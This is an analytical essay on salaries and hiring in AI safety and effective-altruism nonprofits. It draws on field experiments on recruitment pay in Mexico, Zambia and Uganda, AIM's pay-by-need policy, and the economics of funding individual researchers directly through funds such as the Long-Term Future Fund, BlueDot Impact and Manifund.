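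A former chief economist of the research organisation IDinsight, who also sits on the board of the think tank Rethink Priorities, replied that both organisations had lost "a steady drumbeat of top talent" to funders, including GiveWell and Coefficient Giving. Foundations rarely run short of money, while nonprofits have to worry about how donors will react to the salaries on their public tax returns. The commenter had worked in both kinds of organisation and found giving money away easier and more fun than raising it, and so thought funders should not need to pay more to attract equally good people. Another commenter added that funders are more stable employers, which matters most to staff with children and mortgages.

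Jayachandran knew of two recent cases in which charities wanted to hire someone from GiveWell or the Gates Foundation. Both candidates were keen, but the charities could not match their salaries. Matching them would have meant paying the new recruit more than their supervisor, so the charity would have had to raise many other people's pay as well. The preferred candidate was not enough better than the next one to justify the cost. These cases are real examples of the problem described earlier with the $410,000 hire.

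Others thought GiveWell was competing with companies more than with charities. One commenter went through the careers of its best-paid staff, including a chief executive who came from the hedge fund Bridgewater, and concluded that most could earn more in business. Another commenter, who had doubted this, changed their mind. If that is right, lower pay at GiveWell might send its staff back to finance instead of to other charities. But people who could earn more in business would not necessarily go there. Jayachandran therefore asked GiveWell and Coefficient Giving to publish figures on where their staff came from, where they went next and what they earned in each job.

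To make leaving easier, Coefficient Giving has begun offering a modest severance payment to staff who resign voluntarily, according to one of its grantmakers, who said that several colleagues had since left for lower-paid jobs at other nonprofits. Such a payment helps more with the risk and expense of moving than with a permanent cut in salary. If someone earning $200,000 received three months' pay, the $50,000 would cover the drop in salary for only the first year of a $150,000 job. The grantmaker admitted that it was hard to say whether more people would leave if Coefficient Giving paid less.

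Both funders set pay by looking at similar employers. Coefficient Giving checks its salaries against other foundations', and a GiveWell employee said GiveWell's written policy did not consider how pay affects where talented people work across the sector. If foundations compare salaries only with one another, the gap between their pay and their grantees' pay can widen at all of them. Some staff give away much of their pay, including the Coefficient Giving grantmaker, who had donated or turned down over half of that year's income. Jayachandran replied that this does not justify the high salaries, because the employer could pay less and donate the difference itself.

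The new AI money is likely to make this competition fiercer. Sharp's *Building the Talent Market to Meet New Philanthropic Ambitions* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, December 2026) describes funders and AI labs' social impact teams that need to grow quickly to give away far larger sums. Many want to recruit people who learned the skills that grantmaking requires at nonprofits and global development organisations, and will pay them far more than those organisations could.

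AI safety nonprofits are exposed to the same risk. Coefficient Giving says it is short of staff time, and anyone who has run a safety research team is an obvious candidate to assess grants to others. Hiring that person may be good for the field. A grantmaker who directs $20 million a year and makes it 5 per cent more useful adds the equivalent of $1 million, which could easily exceed the value of the research they would have done. Still, the nonprofit they leave has to pay for a replacement, and it may have to raise other employees' pay to stop them from leaving too. The funder could cover the $250,000 replacement cost in the example with a little over 1 per cent of what its new grantmaker gives away in a year.

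## Does higher pay bring in new researchers, and the right ones?

A raise can also be worth its cost if it attracts someone who would not otherwise have applied. But a higher salary might bring a nonprofit more applicants but not better ones, or attract able people who care little about the risks from AI.

Some of the best evidence comes from field experiments on public service jobs in poorer countries, in which economists varied what job adverts offered and compared the people who applied.

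### Higher salaries in Mexico

In 2011 the Mexican government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in 167 of the country's most deprived municipalities. The programme randomly set the salary at 106 recruitment sites (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013, *Strengthening State Capabilities*). Candidates at 65 of them heard that the job paid 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, and candidates at the other 41 heard 3,750. Applicants took a three-hour exam that tested their intelligence, personality and motivation for public service.

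The better-paid sites drew about 23 applicants each, compared with 18 at the other sites. That is 26 per cent more, but the difference could be due to chance. There is clearer evidence that higher pay changed who applied. Applicants at the better-paid sites had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their last job and scored higher on the intelligence test. The number who had previously earned over 5,500 pesos roughly doubled.

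These applicants did not seem to care less about public service than those at the other sites. They scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about it, although fewer had done charity work in the past year (51 per cent, compared with 61 per cent).

Higher pay also helped to fill the jobs. The programme randomly chose which eligible candidates to approach first. Of those, 58 per cent took the job at the higher salary and 43 per cent at the lower one. Much of the gap came from people recruiters could no longer reach a few weeks after the exam, perhaps because they had found other work.

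Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi combined the two effects into a supply elasticity of about 2.15, which implies a pass-through of 32 per cent if everyone earns the same. Leaving out the rise in applications, which is uncertain, lowers the elasticity to 1.07 and raises the pass-through to 48 per cent. Both figures are for a single employer, and the supply of workers to a whole field is normally less elastic.

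Pay mattered most when the job was far away. Among candidates whom recruiters reached, about 80 per cent accepted a post within 100 km of home, whether offered the lower or the higher salary. When the post was more than 200 km away, 25 per cent accepted at the lower salary and about 80 per cent at the higher one. A safety nonprofit that asks people to move to San Francisco may therefore gain more from raising pay than one that lets them work from home.

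### Better careers in Zambia

In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020), Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues varied career prospects instead of pay. Zambia's government was recruiting community health workers in 48 districts. In half of them, recruitment posters presented the job as a first step towards becoming a nurse or clinical officer. In the other half, they emphasised helping the community. None mentioned a salary.

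The career posters did not bring in more applicants, but they attracted people with better exam results. These applicants seemed on average to care a little less about their communities, though that may be due to chance. The difference disappeared among the best-qualified applicants, and the selection panels mostly hired from that group.

All the recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects, so later differences in their work should reflect who had applied. Recruits from the career-poster districts made 29 per cent more home visits and held twice as many community meetings. The share of underweight young children was 25 per cent lower in the areas they served.

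Ashraf and colleagues explain this with a model in which able people have better alternatives, so they apply only if they care a lot about the work. The same reasoning works for AI safety. Suppose a nonprofit pays $250,000 a year. An engineer who could earn $300,000 elsewhere will join only if the work itself is worth at least $50,000 a year to them, while a stronger engineer with a $700,000 offer must value it at $450,000 a year or more.

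If the nonprofit raises its salary to $350,000, the first engineer might join without caring about AI safety. The second would still have to value the work at $350,000 a year to join. If the nonprofit hired at random from its applicants, its staff would be less committed than before. If it could identify the strongest applicants, it would hire people who had given up a lot of pay to come, although some of them might value interesting research more than safety.

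### Discouraged volunteers in Uganda

The results in Uganda were less encouraging. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied part-time health promoters recruited by the development organisation BRAC. These women visit households in their own villages to give health advice and check on mothers and babies. They earn no wage but can sell soap, salt and medicines at a small profit.

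Existing promoters' earnings varied so much that Deserranno could truthfully give very different figures for the same job. Depending on the village, the leaflets gave the highest monthly earnings (200,000 shillings, or about $59), the average (30,000) or the lowest (7,000).

J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda* reports that advertising the highest earnings figure attracted three applicants per vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But the highest figure put off some of the women BRAC most wanted to recruit. An earlier version of the study, in Deserranno (2015), *Essays in Development Economics*, reports that women who had volunteered in health care were 36 per cent less likely to apply when they saw that figure, while women who had never done so were three times as likely.

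Among the women BRAC hired, those from the high-figure villages gave 55 per cent less than those from the low-figure villages when Deserranno gave them a chance to donate privately to a health charity. The recruits from the high-figure villages were also 14 percentage points more likely to quit within two years, and they carried out fewer checks on mothers and babies.

Some of them probably quit out of disappointment, since the leaflets raised their hopes without changing what they earned. Accounting for the recruits' weaker social motives reduces the gap in quitting by about 40 per cent. BRAC now emphasises volunteering more and money less when it recruits.

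### Why the results differ

Deserranno thinks the main reason is that the job was unfamiliar. BRAC was new to these villages, so women used the earnings figure to judge what the work was like. In a separate survey, 47 per cent of those who saw the highest figure thought health promoters worked mainly to earn money, compared with 40 per cent of those who saw the lowest. The Mexican programme was also new, but applicants there presumably had some idea of what a government job involved.

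BRAC also had less to gain from a larger pool of applicants. It chose from two or three women per village, most of whom had a similar education, whereas the Zambian panels interviewed nearly five people per post. The size of the difference may also matter. The higher Mexican salary was a third above the lower one, while the highest Ugandan figure was almost 29 times the lowest.

| Experiment | What the adverts changed | Number of applicants | Their ability | Their motivation |
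|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | Salary a third higher | Up 26%, perhaps by chance | Higher | No lower |
| Zambia | Career prospects | No clear change | Higher | No lower among the best applicants |
| Uganda | Highest earnings instead of lowest | Up from two to three per vacancy | No clear change | Lower |

Incentives that work in other ways do not always improve recruitment. In their slides *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, Voors, Humphreys and colleagues report that financial incentives and community monitoring mattered in a later experiment with agricultural advisers in Sierra Leone, but that there was "no good news" on recruitment.

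American graduate fellowships are a closer comparison to AI safety. Richard Freeman and colleagues studied several decades of applications for the National Science Foundation's fellowships and found that more valuable awards attracted more top students. If the number of awards is fixed, raising their value brings in better students but not more of them.

### From village health work to AI research

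AI safety organisations usually have many applicants of widely varying ability, as the Zambian panels did, so higher pay could well bring them better people. But most machine learning engineers know as little about safety nonprofits as the Ugandan women knew about BRAC. An engineer who has never heard of METR might take its high salaries as a sign of serious technical work, or assume it is an ordinary technology company.

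High pay can also put off people who already know the field. One commenter on *Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* sometimes thought that a very well-paid job was sure to be filled, and so preferred newer organisations that paid less. Another replied that the salary might be high because the job was hard to fill. An employer could avoid this confusion by stating in the advert how long the post has been vacant.

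Judging performance is harder in research than in health work. A supervisor can count a health worker's home visits, but a researcher who cares mainly about interesting problems might publish good papers for years without reducing any risk from AI. A safety nonprofit is therefore less likely than a health service to notice a bad hire quickly, so it has more reason to worry about applicants' motives.

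The pay gap is also much larger in AI safety. The average Mexican applicant's last wage, 4,276 pesos, was between the two advertised salaries, so the higher offer was a raise for many people and the lower one a pay cut. A similar percentage increase, from $300,000 to $400,000, would still leave a nonprofit's salary far below the roughly $950,000 OpenAI might pay a senior researcher. It would probably attract academics and engineers at ordinary companies, but few people with offers from AI labs.

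### Are safety jobs overpaid?

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* claims that many organisations offer entry-level staff much more than they could earn elsewhere, as well as meaningful work and like-minded colleagues. In the comments, its author compared an advert for an office manager in New York, at $85,000 to $100,000, with the city's typical salary for that job, about $55,000. Another commenter answered that an office manager at Google earned $85,000 and that effective altruism had been short of operations staff for over five years. Typical pay for a job title is weak evidence of what a particular candidate could earn elsewhere, which is what matters here.

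Another forum post focused more on the risk that high salaries would attract less committed people. Researchers often choose their own questions, and operations managers help choose new staff, so such employees could gradually change what an organisation does. The writer had seen two of them cause so much conflict in a group of about ten that some of the best staff nearly left. The post suggested paying up to 80 per cent of the market rate, falling to 60 per cent for someone who could earn $200,000. On that scale, a researcher with a $500,000 offer would get at most $300,000, towards the bottom of METR's range.

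Critics objected that low pay mainly selects people who can afford to accept it. One critic knew committed people who supported children, ageing parents, or a spouse who could not work because of a disability or a visa. Another, who had recently worked for much less, wanted to afford a house and a family. This critic also blamed the movement's attitude to pay for its shortage of experienced managers and entrepreneurs.

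Willingness to take a pay cut is also an imperfect guide to someone's motives. A commenter described research on the general public that found a correlation of only about 0.24 between willingness to help others, including distant strangers, and interest in helping as effectively as possible. If that holds for applicants, many who would accept a low salary out of generosity may have no particular interest in AI risk. Another commenter replied that 0.24 is a decent correlation for personality research, and that the questionnaires were designed to predict interest in effective altruism, so they might not measure the two traits well.

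Low pay can be a useful test of commitment because willingness to take a pay cut is harder to fake than a good interview answer. But a nonprofit could instead give finalists a paid trial in which they choose and defend a research question. This would show their judgement as well as their commitment, and it would not exclude people who need a higher salary to support a family.

*Jobs at EA-organizations are overpaid, here is why* proposes a common salary formula, but organisations that agreed to use it could run into legal trouble. A lawyer who had worked on antitrust and AI safety warned in the comments that American courts would very likely treat such an agreement as illegal without considering whether it had affected the market. A funder that capped salaries as a condition of its own grants might run less legal risk. The cap would also stop its grantees from competing on pay for people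 with offers from AI labs.

### AIM's new salary policy

AIM, which trains people to found new charities, was well known for low pay until it changed its policy in 2026. Before the change, all its staff earned roughly £42,000 to £55,000, whatever their seniority. At least three times in 18 months, AIM lost its preferred candidate over a gap of around £5,000 a year.

In a survey that April, 35 per cent of staff said they were at least somewhat likely to look for another job within a year if their salary did not change. Forty-seven per cent relied on a partner, family or friends to make ends meet. This supports the critics' argument, because people without such help may never have applied.

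AIM now pays between £40,000 and £90,000 in London according to need. Employees fill in a private budget, then request a salary and give the main circumstances behind the request. AIM does not negotiate or question how they live. The average salary rose by only about £10,000 and most requests were well below the ceiling, although people outside the organisation had predicted that everyone would ask for the maximum. AIM points out that its existing staff are unrepresentative because they could manage on the old salaries, and it expects future recruits to ask for more.

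An average raise of £10,000 for a little over 20 staff costs at least £200,000 a year. If the raise lets AIM hire two more of its preferred candidates each year, and each stays for three years, AIM will eventually have six of them at a time, at an extra cost of about £33,000 a year each. That could be good value if they are much better than the next-best candidates. Any improvement in retention would add to the benefit. AIM has not yet reported whether the new policy has changed who applies.

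Paying by need costs less than raising everyone's salary to what a parent with a mortgage requires, but it would do little to attract someone who wants a lab salary and doesn't need one. It may also be hard to copy in the United States, where employers are generally not allowed to consider such personal circumstances, according to a commenter in the forum debate. AIM had lawyers review its policy before adopting it.

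### Paying lab staff enough to leave

A safety nonprofit could instead pay enough to attract people who do not care about its mission. One writer, in a list of ways to spend very large sums on AI safety, suggested hiring lab employees who are not motivated by altruism. In the most optimistic case, donors might attract 50 exceptional people at $100 million a year each, matching offers that Meta had made, and 200 more junior people at $10 million each. That would cost $7 billion a year, almost four times what funders were expected to give the whole field in 2026.

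The writer doubted the idea and thought donors had much better options for now. Many lab employees are loyal to their companies, and the best ones already have plenty of money. Meta's enormous offers did not seem to attract much top talent. People who enjoy making AI more capable might find safety research dull or be bad at it, and a shortage of managers would limit how many junior people could join. Rising company valuations would also make the idea more expensive.

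At these prices, each recruit would cost an average of $28 million a year. On the earlier estimate, a METR researcher costs about $700,000 with overheads, so the average recruit would have to be worth 40 METR researchers. That seems unlikely if nonprofits can find more people at METR's salaries, though METR says it is struggling to. Existing safety researchers might also demand far higher pay once they had colleagues earning $10 million.

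These offers would also remove the effect that kept the Zambian recruits motivated. A researcher who gives up $500,000 a year to join a nonprofit must value the work. If joining required no pay cut, nonprofits might hire people who don't, and who could go back to a lab as soon as it offered more. Such people might be most useful on tasks whose results others can check, such as building software for experiments or securing a company's computers against theft.

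A more modest version might avoid some of these problems. A nonprofit could match a lab's base salary but not its equity, so that recruits would still give up some pay, or it could offer high pay for a one-year project with a clear result. Either would let a donor test whether lab staff do good safety research before committing billions.

### Are the new hires new to the field?

The argument over METR's staff, described earlier, shows how hard it is to judge whether new hires would have worked on AI safety anyway. One of the 14 people Beth Barnes's critic listed had joined straight from an undergraduate degree, after helping with safety research as a student. Another had been partway through a doctorate in theoretical computer science and had spent a summer as a MIRI fellow.

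METR probably did not hire either of them away from another safety employer, but both might well have found another job in the field. Barnes said that more than one person on the list had fewer other options because of personal circumstances, such as health or where they could live. Hiring someone in that position takes less from other organisations than you would expect from their CV.

It makes more sense to estimate how likely each person was to do safety work without the job than to label them new or experienced. The table gives this likelihood for ten imaginary hires.

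| Background | Hires | Chance of doing safety work anyway | Researchers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced in AI safety | 3 | 90% | 0.3 |
| Students with some safety experience | 4 | 60% | 1.6 |
| Engineers from other fields | 3 | 10% | 2.7 |
| Total | 10 | | 4.6 |

At $700,000 each, the ten hires cost $7 million a year, or about $1.5 million for each researcher added to the field. The three engineers account for more than half of the increase in researchers, so an organisation that wants to enlarge the field should recruit from outside it.

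Higher pay could bring new people into AI safety, because those it persuades may differ from the average recruit. Someone who has wanted to work on AI safety for years would probably have come for less, while an engineer with no connection to the field might need an extra $50,000. But the raise could mostly attract people from lower-paying safety nonprofits, who are more likely to see the advert, so where an employer advertises may matter as much as what it pays.

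A similar worry came up when AIM raised its salaries. A reader asked whether better-paid staff jobs would tempt people away from founding charities, since many new charities cannot afford to match the pay. AIM replied that only four of its 20 or so staff had been founders on its programme, and that most people who want to found a charity are not looking for a staff job. It also hoped that better pay would attract more people to both staff jobs and founding charities.

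Entry programmes bring people in for less money than raises do. MATS pays participants a stipend while they spend a few months on research with an experienced mentor, so they can try safety work before giving up a career elsewhere. At $5,000 a month, the top of AIM's new standard range for trainees, a three-month stipend would cost $15,000. The $500,000 spent on 10 per cent raises for 20 researchers in the earlier example would pay for 33 such stipends, although mentors' time, office space and compute would add a lot to the cost.

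The share of alumni who now work in AI safety will overstate a programme's effect, because applicants are already interested in the field and the programme picks the most promising. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, as the study of American energy grants did. If half of those who got in and a quarter of those who missed out were working on safety three years later, the programme would have added one researcher for every four places. At $15,000 per stipend, each additional researcher would cost $60,000, before the programme's other costs and the researcher's salary.

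## What is the case for paying researchers' salaries directly?

Most of the money donated to safety organisations becomes somebody's income, so a donor could instead pay a researcher directly to work independently. The donor, or a fund acting for the donor, would then choose the researcher.

Employers also choose people, though, and usually know more about them than donors do. They can give candidates a trial task, redirect researchers when a project fails, and dismiss them if nothing works. A donor has reason to bypass employers only if employers have overlooked a good researcher, cannot hire that person, or add less value than they cost.

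### What a donor might gain

The most obvious gain is lower overheads. An independent researcher has no personnel department or manager, and may be happy to work from home.

Direct funding also reaches people no organisation employs, such as an engineer who needs six months to retrain or a mathematician with an unusual idea. A Long-Term Future Fund manager wrote in late 2024 that more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to the fund. Nonprofits that were short of managers could not have hired them all, and grants let some of them continue their research while they looked for a job.

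A funder that deals with individuals can also check whether they would have had similar support without its money. Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* warns that it may turn down promising applicants who already have equivalent support. A donor to an organisation can rarely find out which staff would have stayed without the donation. But generous stipends compete with nonprofit salaries, so direct grants can push up pay across the field, as donations to organisations can.

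Another argument for paying researchers directly is that it makes them more independent of AI companies. These companies pay for a large share of technical safety research, and people who hope to work at a lab may be reluctant to criticise it. Grantees don't work for a lab, but they are only as independent as their funder. Much of the new funding will come from Anthropic's staff, and Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* notes that many of the best grantmakers on its platform have been lab employees. A researcher on a six-month grant will also need a job soon, quite possibly at a lab.

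Finally, a donor could promise a researcher several years of income, long enough to attempt slow work that might fail. Few funders do this. In 2022 and early 2023, most of the Long-Term Future Fund's research stipends lasted between three months and a year. Exceptions included a grant of $100,000 over two years for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical work on alignment. A permanent job at a nonprofit with healthy reserves is usually more secure than any of these grants, so security is currently the weakest part of the case for paying researchers directly.

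### Who funds individuals

The Long-Term Future Fund was the best-known source of such grants until it closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the fund's managers wanted to do other work and that many more funders now make such grants. About $2.8 million of the remaining money is going to existing applicants and other projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

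The old fund published its rule of thumb for pay in 2023. A manager estimated what the applicant would earn for similar industry work where they planned to live, and compared the request with 70 per cent of that. If the two were close, the fund paid the requested amount. If not, the manager considered an adjustment, and was more likely to cut a high request than to raise a low one.

A reader asked why the fund did not match academic pay instead, and pointed to the University of California's salary scale. Others replied that professors accept lower pay partly in return for prestige and tenure, which a grant cannot offer. They also doubted that the scale was a good guide to pay in computer science, where one Berkeley professor earned over $300,000 and a second-year assistant professor about $150,000.

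The fund was less generous than this debate suggests. Several of its year-long stipends were between $80,000 and $120,000. If the fund followed the rule for those stipends, the recipients could have earned roughly $114,000 to $171,000 in industry, far less than a frontier lab pays a senior researcher. One year-long grant was larger, at $220,000.

The 70 per cent rule has no obvious replacement. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists a typical range of $10,000 to $150,000 per grant, with grants rarely exceeding $300,000, but no formula for stipends. The fund started with about $1 million and is trying to raise several times more.

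Coefficient Giving pays for degrees, unpaid internships, sabbaticals and periods of independent study. Its examples range from three months of study to a full doctorate. Applicants propose a budget, and Coefficient Giving may change the grant's amount or length if they receive other income. Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions* reports $6.7 million in grants to individuals under this programme for 2022 to 2024.

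BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that runs courses on AI safety, has become a large funder of individuals. Its *Career Transition Grants* offer $20,000 to $200,000, depending on the applicant's plans and needs, to people who will work full-time on moving into AI safety or biosecurity. It also makes rapid grants of up to $20,000, which it decides on in about five days.

Manifund gives budgets to "regrantors", most of whom work in the field, and each decides alone what to fund. Applicants post a proposal and a budget, and Manifund publishes the amount, the names of both parties and the regrantor's reasons. Pay depends on what the applicant asks for and what a regrantor will give. A 2023 grant of $7,200 paid for five weeks of the philosopher Rob Long's time, equivalent to $75,000 a year. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists $32,000 for someone to spend three months moving into AI safety,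 equivalent to $128,000 a year if it all went on pay.

| Programme | Given so far | Average grant | How the amount is set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closed) | $35M since 2017 | $42,000 | About 70% of industry pay, then adjusted |
| Transformative AI Fund | About $1M to start with | Typically $10,000–150,000 | No stated formula |
| Coefficient Giving career funding | $6.7M in 2022–24 | Not stated | Applicant's budget, with other income considered |
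| BlueDot career transition grants | $5.3M in 84 grants | $63,000 | Plan and needs |
| BlueDot rapid grants | $4.3M in 1,362 grants | $3,200 | Applicant's plan and budget |
| Manifund regrants | $5.1M in 331 grants | $15,400 | Applicant's request and regrantor's judgement |

Some of this money went to organisations or paid for things like travel, so the averages are not average salaries. Manifund's average is also low because several regrantors often contribute to one project.

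A newer platform, *Lightcone Commons*, recommends grants to individuals, charities and companies. It expects to move about $20 million in its first round and hopes to run another every three months.

### Why the money often needs a fiscal sponsor

A donor can send money directly to a researcher, but many of AI safety's new donors will hold their money in donor-advised funds. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* points out that most of these accounts can pay only registered charities. The researcher then needs a fiscal sponsor, which Gund Foundation's *The Role of Fiscal Sponsors* defines as a charity that manages money for people whose work furthers the charity's own mission. Manifund acts as a fiscal sponsor, arranging the grant agreement and sending the payment.

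Nonprofit Law Blog's *How to Make Grants to Fiscally Sponsored Projects* describes two common models. In the comprehensive model, the project is part of the sponsor, which can employ the researcher and provide benefits. In the other, the researcher stays separate and receives the money from the sponsor as a grant. Either way, the sponsor is legally the grantee. Its board has the final say on how the money is used, as the Effing Foundation, a small American grantmaker, tells its grantees. The donor can recommend a researcher but gives up legal control of the money.

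The Effing Foundation says the usual fee is about 10 per cent. Manifund asks regranting donors for 5 per cent, and Lightcone Commons charges 3 per cent, plus another 2 per cent to pay the people who evaluate applications.

### What happens to a grant of $150,000

Suppose a donor has $150,000 to pay for a year of one American researcher's work. The figures below are assumptions, except for the 5 per cent fee. Supervision takes a tenth of the time of a manager who costs the employer $200,000 a year.

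| | Grant to the researcher | Grant to an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal sponsor's fee | $7,500 | none |
| Desk, accounts and administration | $7,500 | $20,000 |
| Supervision | none | $20,000 |
| Health insurance and pension | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Compute and travel | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Left for pay, before all taxes | $105,000 | $80,000 |
| Take-home pay, if taxes total 30% | $73,500 | $56,000 |

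The Effing Foundation's *Do I have to pay taxes on grant funds I receive?* says that stipends a funder pays directly to an individual are taxable in the United States. The table uses one tax rate for both cases because self-employed Americans generally pay the employer's share of payroll tax as well as their own.

The researcher takes home $17,500 more with the direct grant. But $20,000 of the $25,000 difference before tax comes from not paying for a manager. If the researcher needed a paid mentor for the same number of hours, the direct grant would save only $5,000. If the sponsor's fee were also 10 per cent instead of 5, the direct grant would cost $2,500 more than employment.

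The employer's costs in the table are reasonable. The whole grant is a little under twice the researcher's salary, in line with the rule of thumb used earlier. The City of Portland's *Fiscal Sponsorship FAQs* allow up to 25 per cent of a grant for sponsorship and overheads together. That would be $37,500 here, close to the $40,000 the employer spends on administration and supervision.

The donor would have to give the employer $175,000, or about 17 per cent more, to leave the same $105,000 for pay. Employment is worth the extra money if a manager and colleagues raise the value of the researcher's work by more than 17 per cent. That seems likely for somebody new to research, but much less certain for an experienced mathematician with a clear plan and a few collaborators.

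### Working alone

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers acknowledged that working on a grant can be isolating. One of them wrote in 2024 that grantees often had quite a poor experience, and welcomed programmes that provided mentors and an organisation to belong to. The managers' 2023 explanation of stipends listed what grantees lacked, including health insurance, an office and operational support.

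Funders can provide some of this themselves. BlueDot Impact asks for a short weekly update, arranges regular conversations about whether to continue with the plan, and introduces grantees to people who can help. Coefficient Giving gave one grantee, Bryce Cai, living expenses and a week at Constellation, a shared workspace for AI safety researchers. But this help takes staff time, and a funder that supervises its grantees closely has taken on much of an employer's job.

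Weak supervision also makes failure harder to notice. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 of the Long-Term Future Fund's grantees, who received $1.41 million, asked it not to publish reports on their grants, which made their work harder for donors to judge. Some had reasonable motives, such as not wanting a small early grant to associate them with a movement for the rest of their careers.

Manifund's rule that everything is public solves this but excludes some applicants. It also makes failure more personal than it would be inside an organisation. Sempere (2021) assessed earlier grants in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, but most of the individual verdicts stayed private, partly because a bad public review might hurt somebody who had taken a sensible risk. A funder could compromise by publishing what each grantee produced and keeping its own verdict private.

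### Gaps between grants

A researcher on short grants may not know until the last month whether the next one will arrive. Someone on six-month grants with an 80 per cent chance of renewal each time has about a 51 per cent chance of being funded for two years without a break.

Funders sometimes run short of money. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40 per cent of the grants it wanted to make because it did not know how much money it would have. One applicant had emailed twice in four months without a reply. After the FTX Future Fund collapsed, Open Philanthropy gave $753,162 to help individual grantees with their career plans. An employer with reserves could have kept paying its staff while it looked for another donor.

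Besides committing money further ahead, a funder could let grantees keep what they earn from part-time work, which would help them save for a gap in funding. Coefficient Giving's policy of reconsidering a grant when other income arrives makes its money go further but may discourage grantees from earning extra income. BlueDot Impact requires full-time commitment and asks grantees who find a full-time job to return unspent money.

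### The grantmaker's time

Small grants take up grantmakers' time, which is scarce. A former Coefficient Giving grantmaker estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigated and recommended AI safety grants full-time. Giving $100 million to individuals at BlueDot's average of $63,000 would take nearly 1,600 grants. If each grant took ten hours, that would occupy almost nine full-time grantmakers for a year, not counting time spent on unsuccessful applications. The same person expected AI safety grantmakers to direct more than $1 billion in 2026.

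This may be why large funders often avoid small grants. Manifund reports that Longview rarely considers anything under $200,000. Smaller funders are short of time too. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes a grant round, open to many causes, that funded 42 of 654 applications. The round turned away some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth.

Manifund uses many part-time regrantors. It argues that the first $100,000 each of them grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each knows of a few opportunities that others have missed. This is plausible for the first few grants, but regrantors lose the advantage once they have used up their best ideas. Small programmes can also start quickly. According to *Find funding fast*, Leo Gao asked Manifund for help with the logistics of giving microgrants and launched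 the programme the same day.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* disagrees that hours of evaluation are the main limit on giving away billions well. It says that noticing important ideas that others underrate matters more, and that people who do research or run organisations are better at this than full-time grantmakers. If so, a fund could hire a dozen more evaluators and still miss the people direct grants are meant to find.

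### Charity law and friends

Grants to individuals also create legal work. The Long-Term Future Fund was part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and some of the grants its managers most wanted to make, including some to individuals, took up a disproportionate amount of the charity's time and exposed it to more risk. Over time, this affected which applications the managers would consider. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report in *December 2021* that the fund referred two grants, totalling $110,000, to private funders. Individual donors who are willing to give up the tax deduction can fund things that a charity would find difficult.

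Favouritism is harder to deal with. A commenter on the fund's closure expected many recipients of its remaining money to be friends and former colleagues of the people giving it out. Most of that money will go through Lightcone Commons, which was started by Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers. Lightcone waived its fees to avoid a conflict of interest, but the commenter said the larger risk was bias in who gets funded.

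Conflicts of interest are inherent in this method because the person who knows most about an unknown researcher is often a friend or former supervisor. A funder that excluded everyone with a connection would lose much of the information that makes direct funding worthwhile. Publishing the connection is a reasonable compromise. For example, one Manifund regrantor who gave $50,000 to Lightcone disclosed that her employer was working with Lightcone on new projects. Disclosure lets other people object to grants that were made, but it doesn't show them which researchers were never considered because the funder didn't know them.

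### Does the researcher have to live in San Francisco?

A forum user called dy objected to funding researchers in the world's most expensive places at a discount from what Google would pay them. dy argued that doctoral students and postdocs make many of the important discoveries in science for much less pay. A funder could hire twice as many people at half the salary, dy suggested, and the larger group might be a better place to work. Somebody replied that finding the most capable people mattered far more than how high salaries looked.

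In another discussion, a commenter claimed that $150,000 a year would hire three top professors from Eastern European universities. Someone else was confident that any top professor who asked for $50,000 to work on AI safety would get it immediately, but said that such people were not applying. If that is true, funders are failing to reach cheap researchers rather than turning them away, and should spend more on finding applicants in places where few people have heard of the field.

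The Long-Term Future Fund's rule already adjusted for location, since it started from pay where the applicant planned to work. A six-month stipend in Buenos Aires cost $6,000, while several other six-month stipends cost around $50,000. The criticism about paying Bay Area rates everywhere is therefore unfair to that fund, although it may be right about organisations that expect staff to move to San Francisco.

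Location still affects the quality of the work. One researcher on $150,000 costs as much as three on $50,000, so the first must be three times as productive as each of the others to justify the salary. If each also needs $20,000 of supervision, the first must be about 2.4 times as productive. A strong researcher surrounded by experienced colleagues might be that much more productive than a newcomer working alone, but probably not that much more productive than an equally able person in a small group in Warsaw or Prague.

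Location is one of the better arguments for direct funding, because a grant can pay somebody where they already live, whereas a nonprofit in California may need them to move or to work on its schedule. But there are more than 20 countries where BlueDot Impact cannot send money, including India and China, which have some of the largest pools of machine learning talent outside the United States.

### What the grantees went on to do

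Sempere's review, the most careful outside assessment of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, covered 23 grants from late 2018 and early 2019, totalling $803,650. By the time of the review, the recipients had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere judged that six grants did better than expected, five did as well as expected and six did worse. Sempere had too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money.

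The success rate for the 23 grants is 48 per cent if all those with unknown outcomes failed, and 65 per cent if they did as well as the rest. The lower figure is probably too pessimistic, because Sempere relied mainly on short internet searches and later found that some grantees with no apparent output had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Sempere also left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest. Not all of the 23 grants paid salaries; one kept a community centre in Moscow open.

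Applicants who had already done the kind of work they proposed were much more successful. This weakens the case for direct funding, because they are also the people most likely to find a job or another funder. The best candidates may be people with a good record in work that no employer currently wants, such as research on an unfashionable topic.

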